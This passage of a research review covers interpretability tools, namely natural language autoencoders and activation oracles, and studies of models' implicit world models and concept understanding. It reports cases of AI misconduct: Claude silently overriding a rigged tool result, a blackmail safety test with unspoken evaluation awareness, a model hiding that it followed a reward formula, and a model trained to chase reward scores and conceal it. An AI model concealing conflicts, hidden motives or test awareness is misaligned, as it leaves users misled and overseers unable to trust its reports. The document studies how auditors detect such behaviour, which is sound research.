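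In the main stage of training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and becomes more likely to write the ones that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, although some gains were small. On one test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 percent.

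### Why good reconstruction does not make a sentence true

Suppose the Korean passage in the example never mentioned King Sejong. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.2) from any description of Korean court history, the false detail does not affect the loss, so training does not discourage it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

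Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. He took a publicly released NLA for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative:

dependence on a claim = reconstruction score of the original text − score after changing the claim

The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the method found a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. A rough correction raises the share to about 7 percent. The other claims may still be true, since a true claim doesn't have to affect the reconstruction, but a high score is very weak evidence for any one of them. The score stayed high after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto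 hid the content words, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the gist.

A false claim can also improve reconstruction. In the example, the verbaliser might write "Sejong" for tense passages and "Jungjong" for calm ones, and the reconstructor could learn this private code even if the text mentioned neither king. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models whose true content he knew. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of these codes.

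Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But "Sejong" would still be "Sejong" in French, so these tests can't rule out a code made of false facts. In some early runs without the summary stage, the descriptions became garbled while FVE went up.

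### A rigged tool and an unreported conflict

While testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one case, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its instructions described the tool's output as hidden from the user and told it to report results accurately.

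A user would reasonably have assumed that the tool had returned 491. As with the sum 36 + 59, checking the arithmetic would have revealed nothing. Anyone reading the log of the tool call would see the conflict immediately, but not why Claude disregarded the tool's result.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that answer when it replied. They also mentioned deception and awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

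They then made an attribution graph, which showed features for numbers ending in 91 already active while Claude was reading the problem. Both this early result and the tool's 492 influenced Claude's written answer, but the early result had more influence. The graph therefore supports the account of where 491 came from. It does not show whether Claude noticed the conflict or meant to hide it, since Claude could have written 491 either way. The lack of any earlier mention of deception is also fairly weak evidence against a plan, because an NLA reads one layer at a time and can miss what is present at another.

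In another case, the descriptions led to evidence that anyone with access could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

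### False claims about the input

A reader can check an NLA's description of the input against the input itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, includes a description that refers to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text Claude was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such confabulations by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions and judge each against the source. They considered the judge generally reliable, though it sometimes made mistakes.

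False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training even as reconstruction improved. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the passage's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real set of royal annals that the text did not mention.

Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Such repetition is useful evidence but not proof, because the same verbaliser writes every description and can repeat a mistake. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

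Penalising false claims directly works better when used briefly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it found false. The NLA's checkable claims became substantially more accurate. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

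They also found that descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem.

### Claims about what the model believes

There is no source text for checking a claim that Claude suspects something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the confabulation analysis covers only claims about the input. A verbaliser that produces a false quotation could also produce a false report of suspicion. It might do this more or less often than it misquotes, and we can't tell which from the error rate for quotations.

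This matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer was having an affair and was about to have it shut down. Claude did not blackmail him, and it never suggested in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's text included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If Claude did suspect a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real case.

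The researchers could not observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they varied conditions that should affect that belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed as expected. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

- They compared tests with real use. Anthropic's figures are 26 percent for a well-known coding benchmark, 16 percent for a test of destructive actions in coding, and less than 1 percent for ordinary chats.
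- They added a pattern associated with being tested to Claude's activations, or subtracted it. The measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same, but several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results fit the claim that the NLA detects unspoken suspicion, but each has another possible explanation. Test questions are recognisable as such, so the verbaliser might infer a test from content Claude had represented, even if Claude had not inferred one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could make inferences beyond what the activation encodes. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as showing test awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Adding the pattern shows that the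 verbaliser can recognise it, but doesn't rule out the verbaliser reporting it when it is absent.

The percentages also don't measure how strongly Claude believed anything. The 26 percent could come from a single description in each of those transcripts, which would be about 0.5 percent of all the descriptions. On the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than Claude stated it openly, so it misses some cases.

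A more direct test is to change a description and observe the effect on Claude. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced the idea of a reward with a penalty in the NLA's text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. This is evidence that the description captured something that influenced Claude's choice. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

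Other tests used hidden facts that the researchers knew. In one, researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed its training process would score highly, and to conceal this. Anthropic reports that AI auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools. Bazzani and Mossing found that the small model Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself. An NLA can therefore reveal information that the model holds but does not report, though it often fails to do so.

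NLAs have been less successful at showing why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B thirty questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, then asked a judge to decide from the NLA's text whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and changes to the NLA that helped on other tests did not help here. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

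### Asking questions about activations

An NLA's description may not cover what the reader wants to know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to answer specific questions about activations. An activation oracle receives one or more activations and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" It learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions and tasks that involve predicting nearby words.

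In a standard test, researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then ask the oracle for the word. On this and three other auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat earlier methods for reading activations. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

The question can also cause the oracle to answer wrongly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points. They asked one oracle about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, and it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They find such errors harder to recognise than an NLA's because the oracle can build a plausible answer around the question.

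*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on a secret-keeping model's activations made it worse at reading that model. An oracle trained on the unmodified model named the secret word in 94 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35 percent for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

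A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's own internal state, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the effect of the oracle's training from some middle layers also made the right word more likely again. One possible reason is that the oracle learns to ignore a concept present in every training example, since it never helps distinguish one answer from another. The result comes from one base model, five words and an artificial game, and the gap was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. Still, an auditor should not take an oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

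### Measuring an oracle's confidence

An auditor could discount bad guesses if the oracle gave a reliable sign of its confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five possible signs on four oracles, with 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each combination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 percent means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

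| Source of confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 56–78 points | 40–53% |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 7–43 points | 64–81% |
| Probability of the answer's words | 22–43% | 4–26 points | 67–91% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 6–18 points | 72–89% |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 8–13 points | 92–96% |

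The confidence figure an oracle writes is unreliable. One oracle wrote 100 percent almost every time but was right 22 percent of the time, so its calibration error was 78 points. Scoring every candidate word gives the best confidence estimates. It also finds more secrets, because generic replies such as "password" can't displace the right word. But it requires a list that contains the answer, which someone looking for an unknown hidden motive doesn't have. For such cases, Torrielli and colleagues recommend querying the oracle 20 times and checking how often the answers agree.

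*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on the secret-word game. An oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time overall, and 94.3 percent of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed. That level of agreement occurred in 19.4 percent of cases, so keeping only those cases discarded most of the right answers.

Bauer and colleagues also built AObench, a set of eleven tests that covers invented details, vague answers and whether an oracle notices that a model lacks a key fact. Better training questions, activations from several layers and other changes raised the average chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.435. The score for specific, checkable answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. They call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

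Even a correct answer may not come from anything hidden in the model, because an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. One AObench test checks for this by testing whether the oracle's answers differ when the same words follow different earlier passages. The improved oracle did better on this test, but in an early comparison, a model given the preceding text instead of the activations performed about as well as the oracle. Bauer and colleagues don't consider that result strong evidence, but if it holds up, reading the transcript would be a simpler way to monitor a model.

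## A route planner whose implied street map is wrong

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders require access to a model's activations. If researchers know exactly how a subject is structured, they can also test a model's grasp of it from its outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models that give driving directions in Manhattan this way. The directions were almost always legal, but the street map they implied contained roads that could not exist.

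These models write only turns, such as "north" or "southeast", so the experiment tests their predictions and can't show whether any explanation is faithful. It still matters for explanations because readers tend to treat a correct answer as a sign that the system understands the subject as they do. Different world models can produce the same correct answers, so those answers can't confirm an explanation that assumes a particular model.

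### Taxi rides written as text

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them over a network of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a line of text containing the starting junction, the destination and a list of compass directions. Without providing a map, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next item on the line. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes over streets with randomly altered lengths, and another on random walks.

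The models produced valid routes between new pairs of junctions 96 to 99 percent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 percent of cases. All three models also scored nearly 100 percent on the usual test, which checks whether a street leads in the direction of the model's top choice for the next turn.

### A town with four junctions

An invented town shows what the next-turn test can miss. Its four junctions, A, B, C and D, form a square. Two-way streets run along three of the sides, and no street joins B to D. Every ride starts at A.

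| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A (northwest corner) | east to B, south to C |
| B (northeast corner) | west to A |
| C (southwest corner) | north to A, east to D |
| D (southeast corner) | west to C |

A program with no map can score 100 percent here by answering "west" if the last turn was east and "east" otherwise. After a turn east, the taxi is at B or D, where west is legal. Otherwise it is at A or C, where east is legal. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example from a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, where a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

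They based a better test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. If two routes lead to the same place, the same continuations must be possible after both. In the town, "east, west" and "south, north" both lead back to A. A model that allows "south, east" after only one of these routes has made a compression error, because it treats one place as two.

If two routes lead to different places, some continuation must be possible after only one of them. The route "east" leads to B, and "south, east" leads to D. West is the only legal turn at both, so telling them apart requires looking two turns ahead. "West, south" is possible only from B, and "west, north" only from D. A model that allows the same continuations from both has made a distinction error, because it treats two places as one.

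The scores follow from this:

compression = pairs of routes to the same place after which the model allows the same continuations ÷ all such pairs tested

distinction recall = real separating continuations that also separate the places in the model ÷ all real separating continuations

distinction precision = the model's separating continuations that are real ÷ all the model's separating continuations

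Suppose a model has the right map of the town plus an imaginary two-way street between B and D. Looking up to two turns ahead, the only continuation possible from B but not from D on the real map is "west, south". The model's list of such continuations contains "west, south" and "south", so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. The program with no map allows the same turns after both routes in each comparison above. Researchers need both measures because this program gets a perfect score for compression and zero for recall.

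Manhattan has far too many possible continuations to list, so Vafa and colleagues sampled them for the compression test. For each pair of routes, they drew 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether the model gave every turn in them a probability above 1 percent after the other. The pair failed if any turn did not meet that threshold.

### The scores and the drawn map

| Training routes | Top next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
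|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, it scored 100 percent on that test.

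Compression is a very strict measure. If each continuation had 50 turns, a pair would have to pass 30 × 50 = 1,500 checks. A model that wrongly rejected one turn in 2,000 at random would pass only 47 percent of pairs, about as many as the random-walk model. So a low score could result from either a bad map or rare random errors.

Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the model's rides. They placed the junctions at their true locations and followed each ride, adding real streets wherever they fitted. When a ride took a turn that did not exist, they added a false street to whichever nearby junction let the ride continue longest. The random-walk model's map included streets labelled "northwest" that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, they drew a map from correct rides corrupted at the model's error rate. That map looked much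 closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors alone did not explain the model's map.

Next-turn accuracy hid the fault because it scores each turn separately and considers only the model's top choice. It also follows rides from the test data, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. On a drawn map, each illegal turn appears as a street between two fixed points, where anyone can see that it is impossible. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) requires the model's choice to be legal after every valid sequence, a stricter standard than an average, and uses adversarial sequences to look for failures.

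The wrong map had practical consequences when the model was forced to take detours. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they did this to 1 percent of turns at random, the share of valid rides from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 percent. The random-walk model did far better, completing 74 percent of rides with 75 percent of turns replaced, or 51 percent when the replacement was always the legal turn it rated least likely.

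Vafa and colleagues also gave language models, all now obsolete, puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21 percent of the time. The best score on this measure, called compression, is 53 percent in the paper's table, although the text says that no model exceeded 40 percent.

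### Inside the random-walk model

A map drawn from the model's rides can't show whether a wrong turn happened because the model learned a false map or because it learned a good one and lost track of its position. The control with corrupted rides doesn't settle this, since it introduces isolated errors, and a model that has lost its position makes different mistakes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and concluded that it mostly loses track of its position.

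The researchers averaged the activations at each junction and used the resulting patterns to read the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6 percent of junctions, this reading was right at least 90 percent of the time. Replacing one junction's pattern with another's usually changed the next turn to suit the new position, so the model does use these patterns. The evidence for streets is weaker. When the researchers inserted a junction's pattern and added a turn, the correct next junction responded most strongly for 76.6 percent of streets. A trained probe, a small program that reads information from activations, identified the next junction in 89.2 percent of cases. The researchers call the internal map "highly faithful", which seems a little generous for the streets.

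The model stores 4,516 junction patterns in a small part of its activations, so they overlap. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current junction weakens, and the signal for a wrong junction can become stronger. These situations make up 0.1 percent of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent in rides generated for the drawn map. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of the current junction therefore explains much of the failure, but strengthening the signal did not remove all of it.

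Beckmann and colleagues also found a problem with the compression measure. In 146 pairs of routes, the correct shared junction could always be read from the activations at the end of both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model failed because it made errors later, on the long continuations, not because it represented one junction as two. Moving the destination farther away lowered compression from 0.98 to 0.17, while the position readings stayed almost perfect. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already restricted its version of the taxi test to distances like those in training, so that poor long-range planning would not be mistaken for a bad map.

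The activations also help explain the high next-turn scores. Junctions with the same legal turns have similar activations, so when the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. The program with no map benefits from the same kind of overlap at B and D.

The original verdict is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. By the same 90 percent standard, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7 percent of junctions in one of these models and 17.1 percent in the other. For the random-walk model, the claim that it was "very far from recovering the true street map" now looks too strong. Its internal states imply a mostly correct map even though its behaviour implies a wrong one, and that behaviour would still affect a passenger.

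### Orbits predicted without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had worked out that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force, which also solves problems that Kepler's geometry can't. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

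The researchers then tested its inductive bias, which is what a learner tends to assume when it has to generalise from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets in which the answers depended only on the true state of the system, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers to new inputs. For subjects with a limited number of states, such as board games, the test gives two scores, rescaled so that 1 is perfect:

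respecting state = how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer

distinguishing state = how often two inputs in different states get different answers

These scores resemble compression and distinction, but they measure how the model learns a new task instead of what it already outputs. Orbits vary continuously, so for them the researchers compared the model with an oracle that had the true state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

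The researchers also trained the model to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the model's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers repeated the search on predictions from a simple method that had the true state, it returned Newton's law all five times. The five different formulas show that the model's force predictions followed no consistent law, but they are probably not what the model computes, because the search returns a formula for any set of predictions.

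A smaller test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave mostly poor results. Their training text included plenty of physics, but a model that can state a law may not use it, just as a model can define a concept correctly and then apply it inconsistently. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the orbit model received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it had little chance of computing a force that depends on distance.

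Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep long predictions stable. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from its activations (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The 100-position model predicted more accurately.

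Two models can therefore predict the same orbits well by different means, and here the one that relied on Kepler's geometry predicted better. If each model came with the explanation that gravity pulls the planet towards the sun, that would be true of the planet but would describe only one model's method. Liu and colleagues used a simpler setting, in which every planet orbits the same sun and the force depends on distance alone. They also read the force from the models' activations instead of training the models to predict it, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian model would pass the inductive-bias test.

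### Boards recovered from Othello moves

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a coherent world model comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million random games written as lists of squares. It received no board and no rules, but its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. When they left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

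A probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent when it read an untrained network's activations. The probe was itself a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that it may have computed the board itself instead of finding it in the activations. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering the activations until the probe reported one disc as flipped, after which the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

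Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found the Othello board with a much simpler probe that only adds up weighted activations. The probe was about 75 percent accurate at identifying black and white discs, but 99.6 percent accurate at identifying the current player's discs and the opponent's. People had first looked for a board described by color, but the model represented it by player, which is a harmless example of representation mismatch. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello also learn the board layout.

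The results of Vafa and colleagues' 2024 test are consistent with this evidence. The model trained on random Othello games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27, although about 95 percent of its top moves were legal. As with the taxi rides, random data produced the more coherent model, perhaps because expert players reach only a small share of possible positions.

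In a less favourable 2025 test, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of an Othello transformer on arbitrary labels for different boards. The copies scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, no better than a network with no Othello training (0.71 and 0.84). Models tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, even when the discs differed. The researchers' conclusion that such models don't use the board when they learn new tasks is too strong, given other results in their paper. When they trained both networks to judge which player had more discs, the Othello transformer reached 95.6 percent accuracy and the other 75.4 percent, so Othello training had evidently taught the transformer something useful about boards.

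Even a model with an accurate internal board may not use it for every move. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may have a shortcut when few empty squares are left. Editing the internal board still changed its late moves, so it probably uses both methods. An explanation that attributed a late move entirely to the board would then be only partly faithful.

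## Concepts that people and models do not share

The mismatch in the Othello transformer was harmless because researchers who knew about it could translate the model's description of the board into their own without losing information. A mismatch is harder to notice when a model and its reader use the same word differently, because the difference doesn't show in the text, and harder to describe when the model relies on a concept that people have never named.

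### A correct definition and a failed rhyme

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) study mismatches of the first kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, they asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme clearly and correctly. When they asked it to write text that fitted the scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, and it recognised this when they asked about those words.

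A person who could give that explanation and spot that mistake would be very unlikely to make it. When a model makes it anyway, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake façade villages. This is a problem for anyone who checks an explanation by asking the model what its terms mean. In the invented clinic, a reviewer might ask the system to define "irregular border" and get the textbook definition, even though the system scores smooth ovals as irregular.

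### Why a definition is good evidence about people

Teachers can rely on a few questions because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A teacher can therefore spot the mistake from the definition alone.

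Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant text, such as a possible definition or example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which this is true:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

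A person who answers every question in S correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all of S correctly but its interpretation differs from f\*. Its interpretation must then lie outside Fₕ, so an exam designed for people is not a valid test of that model's understanding.

Real exam questions are not conclusive tests of understanding. Suppose 95 percent of students who understand haikus can define one, and so can 5 percent of those who don't. A correct definition then multiplies the odds that a student understands haikus by 95 ÷ 5 = 19. But a language model is trained on many definitions. If it can produce a correct one 95 percent of the time whether or not it can apply the concept, the ratio is 1 and the definition is no evidence of understanding.

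Students also memorise definitions, so the difference between people and models is one of degree. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing the student understands it.

### Definitions compared with use

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers judged 94.2 percent of the models' definitions correct. Where a model had defined a concept correctly, they gave it three further tasks:

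- In classification, the model decided whether something was an example of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases.
- In generation, it produced an example that met extra conditions, such as a game with a given number of players.
- In editing, it changed a text so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a section missing.

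The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that are wrong. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues double the rate so that 1 means no better than chance. The table gives the share of wrong answers without doubling.

| Task | Reported rate | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
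| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

These models could clearly define concepts more reliably than they could use them. No human group took the test, so it is less clear that people are different. Someone who can define a Shakespearean sonnet may be unable to write one in iambic pentameter, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post shows it. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. The rhyme is a convincing example, but a few such cases can't show how many of the other errors were equally strange.

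A stricter keystone required both a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to answer ten more questions all correctly. This suggests that their errors were scattered across concepts, since a few classification questions should exclude any concept that a model had thoroughly misunderstood. However, ten correct answers is a demanding standard. If errors were independent, a model that was right 72.5 percent of the time would get all ten right for only 4 percent of concepts, and one that was right 95 percent of the time would do so for 60 percent.

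### Inconsistent use and consistently different use

A model that misuses a word may have its own stable meaning for it, which would be a representation mismatch in the ordinary sense, or it may have no stable meaning for it at all. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example.

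GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 percent, so both used the words inconsistently. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2 percent, although it had made many mistakes in the other tasks. Its errors look more like a stable difference in usage, though they could also reflect trouble with the extra conditions or disagreement with the labels. The researchers' conclusion that potemkins reflect internal incoherence therefore fits some models much better than others.

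In an automated version of the test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked its own answers. For example, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked this answer wrong. To catch models that mark every answer correct, the researchers also had them write slightly wrong answers and mark those. In 31 percent of cases, the mark did not match whether the answer was meant to be right or wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues double this figure to 0.62 and describe the result as a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

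That description is too strong, because a careless marking error or a failure to write a wrong answer on request also counts as misunderstanding. The two tests also rank the models' consistency differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself in 4.5 percent of cases on the first test and 43 percent on the second, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in about 30 percent on the first and 18 percent on the second. The subjects differed, but the tests probably don't measure a single trait.

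All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are not estimates for current systems. The argument about definitions applies to any model that may have learned to define a concept separately from learning to use it, whatever the rates are.

### Finding chess ideas that have no name

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found that the program's internal representations corresponded to many human chess concepts. Some of the same researchers then looked for concepts that people did not have, in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later published in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

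AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations. For a given position, the search produces a preferred continuation and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along both and looked for a list of numbers v, the concept vector, that meets this condition at every step:

v · (activation on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activation on the worse line)

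The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Among the vectors that meet the conditions, the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which makes most of them zero. (It also needs some minimum margin, since a list of zeros would otherwise qualify.)

In an invented example with three numbers per activation, the preferred line gives (3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 2), and the worse line gives (1, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 2). The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred line scores of 3 and 4 and the worse line scores of 1 and 1, so the preferred line has more of whatever the first number measures. If a line works by avoiding something, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the preferred line scores lower.

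Schut and colleagues write that the vector motivates the plan, but the condition only requires the vector to score the preferred line higher. The vector could track something that usually appears alongside what causes AlphaZero to choose the plan, as the ruler appeared alongside melanoma.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

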